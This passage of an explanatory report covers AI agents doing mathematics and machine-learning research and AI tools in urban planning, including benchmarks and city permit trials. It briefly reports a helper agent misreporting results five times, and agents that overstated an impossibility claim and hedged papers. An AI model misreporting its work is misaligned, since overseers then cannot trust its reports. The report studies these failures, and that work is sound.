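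The score may understate Astra's ability to find a proof, because writing one out in Lean is a substantial task in itself. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points, with an ordinary proof of 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had put into Lean. An agent with a budget of 300 dollars could find the right idea but run out of money before finishing the formal proof.

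As of 1 September, two of the 68 conjectures had been solved. By 29 October, Epoch AI counted 17 solved conjectures, whether solved with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### 722 manuscripts in a day

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions in 63 percent of these groups and solutions of special cases in another 27 percent. Only 21 percent of the results are counterexamples, so most are general proofs, which are usually harder to find by trial and error.

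OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The 372 groups are about 9 percent of that total, and the claimed full solutions about 6 percent, which is still a very large number of open problems. Each result used roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very loosely price at 100 to 1,000 dollars. It isn't clear whether this includes failed attempts.

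The average also leaves out how much help the most famous results had. Most of the work followed one fixed procedure, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists exceptions. One is a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which people also edited for readability. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, apparently writing about this result: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal".

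OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, would treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Only ten of the results came with the prompts and a summary of how the model reached them.

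### What others have checked

The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated the argument of one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

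About 42 percent of the main results came with a complete Lean proof, though Quanta Magazine puts it at about a third. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious, in the proofs that Lean has not checked.

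An earlier case shows that a Lean proof can leave the human-readable proof unverified. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

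But checking is getting much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how quickly models have learned to translate ordinary proofs into Lean. In May, Meta's attempt to translate 26 textbooks was full of errors. In September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts accepted the result. By November, Anthropic said it could do this in 30 hours. Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 small errors in 47 published papers in the process. If this continues, the share of OpenAI's results that nobody has checked could soon be small.

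Mathematicians want to know why a statement is true and what else follows from it, so correctness alone doesn't convince them. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts "AI garbage", and a colleague of Melissa Lee of Monash University couldn't understand the one about a favourite problem. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he read cited other people's work better. An independent group of mathematicians that advises AI companies called the release the beginning of human understanding of the work, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*.

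OpenAI has withheld more of a later result. It says its model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, rests on firm mathematical ground. Five physicists are keeping the 1,147-page proof private until they are convinced that it is correct, so outsiders cannot yet assess it.

According to Infobae, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. A Lean proof shows that an argument is valid but not who thought of it, so a full record of the model's work would be better evidence of where the ideas came from.

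### Six days on an open question

Most research has no program that can accept or reject the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, therefore used what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's answer. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

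They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One is about the "personas" that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other is about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data that a model was built for. The agents were Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness. Each agent had six days to produce a paper good enough for a top conference, with $3,000 for its own model use, further credit for graphics processors, its own computer and access to the open web.

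The graders rejected both papers, giving the first a 2 and the second a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents did some parts of the work much better than others.

| Part of the work | How the agents did |
|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Not tested: the authors supplied it |
| Forming a hypothesis | Well at first: their ideas resembled the authors' own early ones |
| Designing experiments | Badly: small sets of synthetic or hand-picked data |
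| Running experiments | Very well: hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help |
| Analysing | Calculated carefully but drew conclusions that the evidence could not support |
| Convincing others | Badly: dense, heavily qualified papers that broke the page limit |

The agents did the engineering well. They repaired faulty rented processors, fetched reviews by email and compiled finished papers, though people had to fix one bug in the harness. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in an endless series of technical errors, so even specialists had underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

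### Why both papers failed

The agents gave up good ideas too early. The one working on personas had set aside 42 hours to explore and settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours, and never returned to any in the 110 hours it had left. It then argued that the kind of detector it had sought could not exist. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

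Small experiments often miss real effects. If a small test has a 30 percent chance of detecting an effect that exists, an agent that drops each idea after one negative result will discard 70 percent of its good ideas. These agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis, so they ended up with their least interesting one. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting".

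Another copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts as a conference referee would. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the graders later made. A scientist who got such reviews with days left might have started again with better data. The agents instead added qualifications until the paper claimed so little that it could pass as honest. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools.

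Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, and one agent declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models are poor at judging how much they can do in an hour because they were trained on text by people, who work far more slowly. As the days passed, the agents also forgot instructions, including the page limit and the rule on how long to explore, which is a common failure on long tasks.

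However, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent hid data or invented a positive result. On five occasions a helper agent misreported something, and the main agent caught it every time.

To test whether a better harness would help, the researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The agent found a real dataset to work with this time, but otherwise made most of the same mistakes. It spent its 3,000 dollars in just over two days, which left little for writing.

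Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, had their own preferred answers and are also co-authors of the study. Some members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Still, ordinary blind review would not have been much more reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The scores in this study were also well below the threshold, and the graders gave specific reasons that anyone can compare with the published logs.

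A bigger reservation is that the models were older ones. The study did not include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do this kind of research. A newer agent might well use its time better. But METR's November results are consistent with the study's, since no model had yet designed an evaluation that METR's researchers found useful.

### When a robot runs the experiment

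Laboratory science takes physical work as well as experimental design. In 2023, the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, automated the whole cycle from choosing a recipe to interpreting the result. Software trained on published recipes chose which powders to mix and how to heat them. Robots mixed and heated the powders and took an X-ray measurement of the product, which another program interpreted. If less than half of the product was the intended compound, the system tried a new recipe. The laboratory reported that it made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

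People had built the equipment, set the threshold for success and decided to look for compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. People were also needed to check the results. Chemists including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the X-ray data and argued that the laboratory had made no new materials. They considered the automatic interpretation unreliable and thought many of the products were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the calculations assumed.

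The A-Lab is older than today's agents and used specialised programs, so its results are weak evidence of how well a current model would interpret the same data. Its machines ran experiments day and night, but experts objected to the conclusions the system drew from them. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar pattern in AI research. Robots in this kind of laboratory avoid most of the problems they have in kitchens and offices, because the equipment stays in one place and they need only a few repeated movements.

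### How much faster does AI research go?

If agents can do the engineering, they should make researchers faster, and that matters more to AI companies than whether an agent can write a paper alone. The best outside estimate of the speedup is METR's, a factor of about two at Anthropic, which METR attributed mostly to AI.

A simple formula helps to interpret such a number. Let f be the share of the work that AI speeds up and k the factor by which it does so. If the rest of the work takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

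S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

If engineering takes 70 percent of researchers' time and agents make it ten times as fast, research as a whole goes 2.7 times as fast. If agents did the engineering instantly, the figure would still be only 3.3, because the other 30 percent would take as long as before. Read the other way, a doubling means that AI has sped up at least half of the work. An overall factor of two is therefore what we might expect from agents that are very good at engineering and poor at judgement. (The formula ignores waiting time for processors, which can hold up research however fast the people and agents are.)

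The estimate is not very firm. The bottom of METR's range, a factor of 1.3, would be a useful improvement but hardly a transformative one. Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from redoing the calculation. And the estimate covers progress on well-defined tasks, where AI is likely to help most.

The companies' own claims are weaker still. OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page technical report on the model doesn't mention this. Anthropic has pointed to Claude's rising success in "open-ended" programming sessions, as judged by a language model. OpenAI's records of its researchers' assignments are more informative. They show that agents are better at monitoring experiments than at building complicated systems.

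### Does knowing what to study follow from knowing how to solve it?

In nearly all of this evidence, a person chose the question. Erdős posed the problems, Bloom selected 68 of them, and two papers used their authors' own problems. OpenAI's release may be the exception. Some of its questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at the company had thought of these, and suspect that the model posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this.

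Those who expect agents to learn to choose problems have a good argument based on cost. When an attempt costs a few hundred dollars, a company can try thousands of questions and keep the answers that look interesting, whereas a mathematician has to commit years to one. A model could also learn from the attempts, because a large part of choosing well is judging which problems are solvable, and every success or failure gives exact feedback on that. This knowledge is valuable to others too. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* observes that once Astra's solutions had shown which problems were solvable, people could try other models on the same ones, and some of those models succeeded. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, which would also help people judge which problems are within reach.

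Developers may even be able to train agents to judge quality. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers rejected bad papers far more reliably than the agents avoided writing them. If models are better at judging papers than at writing them, developers can use the reviewing model to train the writing model, as they already use tests to train models to code.

Both graded papers were bad, however, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. A reviewer that rejects everything gives every attempt the same reward, so a model trained on its verdicts learns nothing. Even a fairly good reviewer may not be good enough when good drafts are rare. Suppose one draft in a hundred is worth publishing, and the reviewer accepts half of the good drafts and 5 percent of the bad ones. About 9 percent of the accepted drafts would be good, so training on the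 reviewer's verdicts would mostly reward papers that only look like good research.

Importance is also harder to learn than difficulty because it takes longer to judge. A proof is correct as soon as it is finished, but a question's importance becomes clear when other people build on the answer, which may take ten years and depends on what they care about. A model would need feedback like Buzzard's judgment that seven of 30 papers were relevant to his field, which took an expert's time to produce. The agents in the two NeurIPS projects received such criticism in plain words and still didn't change direction, so good feedback might not be enough.

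Agents will probably learn soon which problems they can solve, at least in mathematics, and will then propose many questions of their own. They are much less likely to learn as quickly which answers people need. The case that they are learning this would be far stronger if specialists began to work on a model's questions without a company announcement drawing attention to them.

Good questions could become scarcer as AI makes problems easier to solve. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has time to develop. This gives researchers a reason to keep promising directions secret. Because models learn which questions are worth asking largely from what people write down, secrecy would also remove some of the best examples from their training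 data.

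## What a city planner does, and how much of it agents can do

A city planner has to recommend one use of land or street space to people who want different things, and often no test can show that she was right. Suppose her city wants a bus lane and she has to work out where to put it. The table marks which parts of her work need sight and which need public authority, a power that the law gives to an office whose holder answers to the public.

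| Part of the work | For the bus lane | Needs sight | Needs public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading maps, surveys and regulations | Finds street widths, loading bays and legal limits | Yes | No |
| Drafting options | Draws three possible routes | Yes | No |
| Forecasting traffic and cost | Estimates delays and building costs | A little, for counting vehicles | No |
| Consulting residents | Holds a hearing and answers objections | Some, since people point at places on a plan | Partly, where the law requires a hearing |
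| Defending a choice | Recommends a route to the elected council | No | Yes, since the council votes and answers to voters |

The last row of the table involves at least three of the five demands of a role: choosing goals, winning cooperation and holding authority. Most research on agents concerns the first two rows.

### How one system lays out a neighbourhood

In *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Zheng, Lin and colleagues trained a model to draft layouts. They tested it on two existing communities in Beijing, Huilongguan and Dahongmen, each about four square kilometres. They kept the roads and homes, treated the rest as vacant land, and had the model place schools, hospitals, shops, offices and parks.

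The model's input is a graph rather than a picture. The graph's nodes are plots, junctions and stretches of road or plot boundary, and a link joins any two that touch. The input also includes the facility to place next and a running count of what the plan already contains.

At each step, the model places a facility by picking a link between a vacant plot and a junction. Facilities are placed in a fixed order by type, starting with hospitals and schools, and hand-written rules set their size and shape. The model therefore decides only where things go, which is still hard because a plan can take 100 steps with thousands of options at each.

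The reward is zero until the plan is complete. Then it is

r = α · Service + Ecology

Service = (1/n) Σ_i (1/5) Σ_j [d_ij < 500 m]

Here n is the number of residential zones, and d_ij is the straight-line distance from zone i to the nearest facility for service j. The five services are education, medical care, work, shopping and entertainment. The bracket counts 1 if the facility is within 500 metres and 0 if it isn't. Ecology is the share of residential land within 300 metres of a park or open space, and α sets how much services matter compared with greenery. (A second stage, with its own reward, adds roads, but these communities already had them.)

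The model practised on over a million plans in about two days and could then draw a new one in less than a second. Eight professional planners did the same job, which takes a person 50 to 100 minutes. None of them matched the model on both service and ecology in either community. In Dahongmen, the model beat the best planner by 13.6 percent on service and 15.4 percent on ecology.

Zheng and colleagues also showed ten pairs of plans to 100 designers, who chose the better plan in each pair without knowing which came from a person. Although the model had a clear lead on the formula, most pairs split the designers fairly evenly. The model's plans won 76 and 85 votes in two of the pairs for Huilongguan.

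### What the reward has already decided

The researchers defined a good neighbourhood when they wrote this formula, before the model placed anything. A school 499 metres away counts fully, while one at 501 metres doesn't count at all. A school within that distance counts as near even if it is across a railway. Every residential zone has equal weight, however many people live there.

The formula also doesn't measure how unequally a plan distributes services among residents. Suppose a community has ten residential zones. One plan gives every zone three of the five services. Another gives six zones all five services and the other four none. Both plans score 0.6, but a council would be unlikely to consider them equally good.

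The weight α matters just as much. To show that the model could plan in different styles, the researchers made one plan that favoured services and another that favoured greenery. The last three columns of the table below are calculated from their results.

| Plan | Service | Ecology | Reward if α = 0.5 | Reward if α = 1 | Reward if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services first | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.31 | 2.02 |
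| Greenery first | 0.43 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.75 |

The greener plan scores higher only if α is below about 1.04. (The two plans also had to contain different numbers of facilities and parks, so α isn't the only reason they differ.) A planner can't work out the right α from a map of Beijing, and using equal weights is still a choice. *Intelli-Planner* (2026), which combines reinforcement learning with suggestions from a language model, weights all its measures equally. In the table, that would favor the greener plan by a hundredth of a point.

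Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that most of their experiments left out hundreds of practical rules, land ownership, public rights of way, segregation and gentrification. They argue that a planner can add such constraints by blocking forbidden actions. This should work for a rule such as "school plots must not be too narrow". Gentrification is harder, because the plan may cause it. A new park raises the ecology score of the homes around it, but may also raise rents enough to force out the people it was meant for. *Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the earlier land-use model doesn't decide how densely to build, and leaves out transit capacity and whether development is feasible in built-up areas.

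Language-model agents can do this kind of work without a purpose-built graph. *CityPlanner* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a folder with data on part of a Chinese city, a list of possible sites, the constraints and a program that scores plans. The agent writes code, submits a plan, reads the score and revises the plan. The tasks are assigning land uses, adding roads and placing charging stations. These are the scores for medium-sized areas (higher is better).

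| Method | Land use | Roads | Charging stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best conventional search program | 0.456 | 0.729 | 0.437 |
| Best reinforcement learning model built for the task | 0.289 | 0.256 | 0.175 |
| Best general agent, without special training | 0.364 | 0.579 | 0.444 |
| CityPlanner, a small model trained on these tasks | 0.459 | 0.735 | 0.462 |

CityPlanner's lead over conventional search is smaller than the usual variation between runs, so the two perform about equally well. But the agent can handle all three tasks, whereas someone has to redesign the search program for each. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results of the purpose-built models to limited training data.

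DeepSeek, a general model, produced plans that met the constraints 17 to 28 percent of the time when it could only write text, and 96 to 100 percent of the time when it could run the scoring program and revise. Before anyone could write such a program for planning a city, somebody would have to decide what it should reward.

### Exams, maps and street images

*UrbanPlanBench* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on 300 multiple-choice questions modelled on China's qualifying exam for planners. Candidates need 60 percent in each of three subjects, and only about one in ten passes. Qwen2-70B was the only model to pass, with 62, 71 and 64 percent. These models are now old, and current ones would probably do much better. The average score was lowest in management and regulations, where models trained mainly on English scored 27 percent and Chinese models 46 percent. Models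 are likely to have similar trouble with any city whose local rules rarely appear in their training data.

Passing the exam's multiple-choice questions doesn't show that a model can read a plan. *PlanBench-V* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with 1,629 questions about 223 planning maps. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 2. On a sample of 300 questions, the best model of 2025, GPT-4o, averaged 1.34. In 2026, Qwen3.6-Plus reached 1.70, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.47), GPT-5.4 (1.43) and Claude Opus 4.7 (1.38).

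Three graduate students in planning averaged 1.38 with the same grader, but they answered only 40 questions, with a different mix of questions. This comparison is too small to show that models read plans better than planners do. Qwen's lead should also be treated with caution, because an older Qwen model drafted the reference answers before planners corrected and rewrote them.

Of the eight kinds of task, the six models from 2026 scored lowest on recognising what is on the map, averaging 1.40. They averaged 1.43 on evaluating a scheme and 1.47 on making a decision, so the scores don't clearly support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that models struggle most with evaluating proposals and choosing between them. The differences are small, and only 29 of the 1,629 questions concern evaluation or decisions. Still, the limits on what models can see seem to affect how they read planning maps too,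 and an agent that misreads a legend may recommend building on a flood plain.

Two other benchmarks go beyond maps. *CityBench* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests models on urban tasks, using satellite images, street images and other data from 13 cities, according to a comparison in *DUDA-Bench* (Song, Ni and colleagues, 2026). *DUDA-Bench* tests how well agents diagnose a city's problems, such as sprawl, heat or unequal access to services. Its tasks are 86 single operations, such as calculating an indicator, and 22 complete diagnoses.

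An agent scores zero on a diagnosis if it names the wrong problem. Otherwise, its score is the average of the share of affected places it found and a measure of how well its evidence matches the reference. On some tasks, an agent gets no credit for location if it marks more than a quarter of the city, so it can't earn that credit by marking everything.

Song and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and found that they did substantially better on single operations than on complete diagnoses. When an agent failed to get a piece of evidence early, its later reasoning usually lacked that evidence too, a common problem in long tasks. The reference answers come from published studies, so an agent would lose marks for a sound explanation that differed from them.

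### Residents played by agents

Consulting residents is slow, and some researchers have tried simulating it. In *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning* (2024), one agent plays the planner and others play residents with different backgrounds. Some residents discuss the plan while the rest listen, and the planner then revises it. In two Beijing communities, the plans were competitive with those produced by reinforcement learning on access to services and greenery. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a system that simulates residents' daily lives and then interviews the simulated residents.

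Such plans may satisfy the residents' needs, but the residents are simulated too, and there is little evidence that they match real ones. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) says these studies capture the variety of values in real communities. But *Large language model empowered participatory urban planning* (2024), which presents one such system, says that the simulated residents do not necessarily mirror the real world and should not replace people.

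A useful test would be to run the simulation before a real consultation, then compare overall support in the two and count the objections the simulation missed. A simulation could correctly predict that 70 percent of a district wants the bus lane and still miss the objection from the pharmacy that receives its deliveries at that kerb.

A better argument for agents in planning is that they could help more real people take part. Evening meetings suit people who are free then and like speaking in public. An agent can answer questions at any hour, in many languages, and in as much detail as the resident wants. In *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), real participants discussed a street project with two agents and asked about things that official leaflets rarely cover, such as who would clear up the leaves. Seventy-four percent of them thought the agents would help other citizens.

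The study reports as a limitation that one agent could not get firm opponents to consider the project's benefits. This may be acceptable, because a city's consultation is supposed to find out what residents think, and an agent that changes their minds is campaigning for the project. The study also shows that the results depend on who takes part. Newspaper comments on the same project were almost entirely negative, while the participants' views apparently were not. Hearing from more residents gives a council better information, but the council still has to decide whose objections should prevail.

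### What cities have handed over

Cities have mostly used AI to check building applications. One of the best-documented cases is Seattle's trial of a tool called CivCheck from March to October 2025. CivCheck is not an agent in the sense used here, because AI reads the applicant's drawings and forms, and then fixed rules check the contents. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* says the tool was tested on 29 past applications and found 87 percent of the staff-identified errors that it had rules for. Staff had recorded 90 reasons for rejection in total, and the tool caught 48 of them, or 53 percent.

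In a second test, on 57 applications, the tool agreed with reviewers on 91.7 percent of 1,262 checks. In 6.4 percent of the checks, or about 80, it passed something that a reviewer wanted corrected. The City of Seattle estimates that the tool could cut the first stage of review from a median of 54.5 days to 29 if applicants fixed every error it found. The report also mentions a reduction of 46 days, which assumes that the tool could automate every check at that stage.

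The tool also required a land survey in four cases where staff had waived it. One site had steep slopes, which normally require a survey, but the work was confined to an existing basement. A reviewer asked the geotechnical team and decided that the slopes didn't matter. A strong agent might have reasoned the same way, but someone would still have to authorize it to waive a safety rule and take responsibility if the slope gave way.

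Seattle wants a larger trial in which applicants may use the tool before going through the normal review. Route Fifty's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (2026) reports that the city was not ready to adopt the tool fully, although the company says it works with more than 20 cities. Route Fifty's *California cities turn to AI to streamline permitting* (2025) quotes an official in California who says that staff "still sign off on every permit".

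In Denver, human reviewers also evaluate the final plans, according to PYMNTS's *AI Tackles the Paperwork Problem Blocking America’s Housing Permits*. The city's planning department cut 59 budgeted positions for 2026, leaving 251. The cuts may be unrelated to the software, but if they leave fewer reviewers, those reviewers would have less time to catch what it misses.

In all these cities, the software checks a design against existing rules. Evidence is much harder to find on agents that help write those rules or choose where a road or park should go. The American Planning Association has started a database of AI uses in planning, and Westerfield and Dulko are still asking planners to send in cases in *Making Sense of Emerging Practice* (2026).

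### Where to put the bus lane

Suppose the planner's preferred route takes one lane of a busy street away from cars. (All the figures here are invented.) In the busiest hour, 1,800 bus passengers would each save four minutes, and 1,200 people in cars would each lose three. The passengers gain 7,200 minutes in total and the people in cars lose 3,600. Let w be the value of a minute lost in a car compared with a minute saved on a bus. The lane is worth having if

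7,200 > w · 3,600

which means if w is less than 2.

Now suppose the city builds the lane, and people in cars lose seven minutes instead of the forecast three because the queue blocks a junction. They lose 8,400 minutes in total, and the lane is worth having only if w is less than about 0.86. A council that counted everyone's minutes equally would have approved the lane and would regret it. Better traffic data or a three-month trial with temporary barriers might have prevented this forecasting error. An agent could help a good deal by testing hundreds of variants of the forecast and reporting which assumptions matter most.

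Suppose instead that the forecast of three minutes is exactly right. One councillor thinks that people who can't afford a car have the stronger claim to the street, and sets w at 0.5. Another thinks of plumbers and carers who can't do their rounds by bus, and sets it at 3. They accept every figure in the forecast but vote on opposite sides, so better forecasting wouldn't settle their disagreement. The city could set w by people's wages, but then a lawyer's minute in a car would count for more than a cleaner's minute on the bus, which is also a judgement about whose time matters.

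In a real dispute, people mix the two kinds of disagreement, partly because "your forecast is wrong" sounds more respectable than "my customers matter more". The planner can separate them by asking each opponent how long a delay he would accept. A trial may settle the matter for an opponent who would accept one minute, but one who would accept none is objecting to something other than the forecast. An agent could ask thousands of residents this question, which no planning department has the staff to do.

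The agent could estimate an average w from their answers, but someone would first have to decide whether to ask only the people who live on the street or also the passengers who ride through it, and that choice could change the result. If the software just adds up minutes, it sets w at 1 without anyone having voted for it. A council may well choose the same value, but voters who disagree can then vote out the councillors who chose it.
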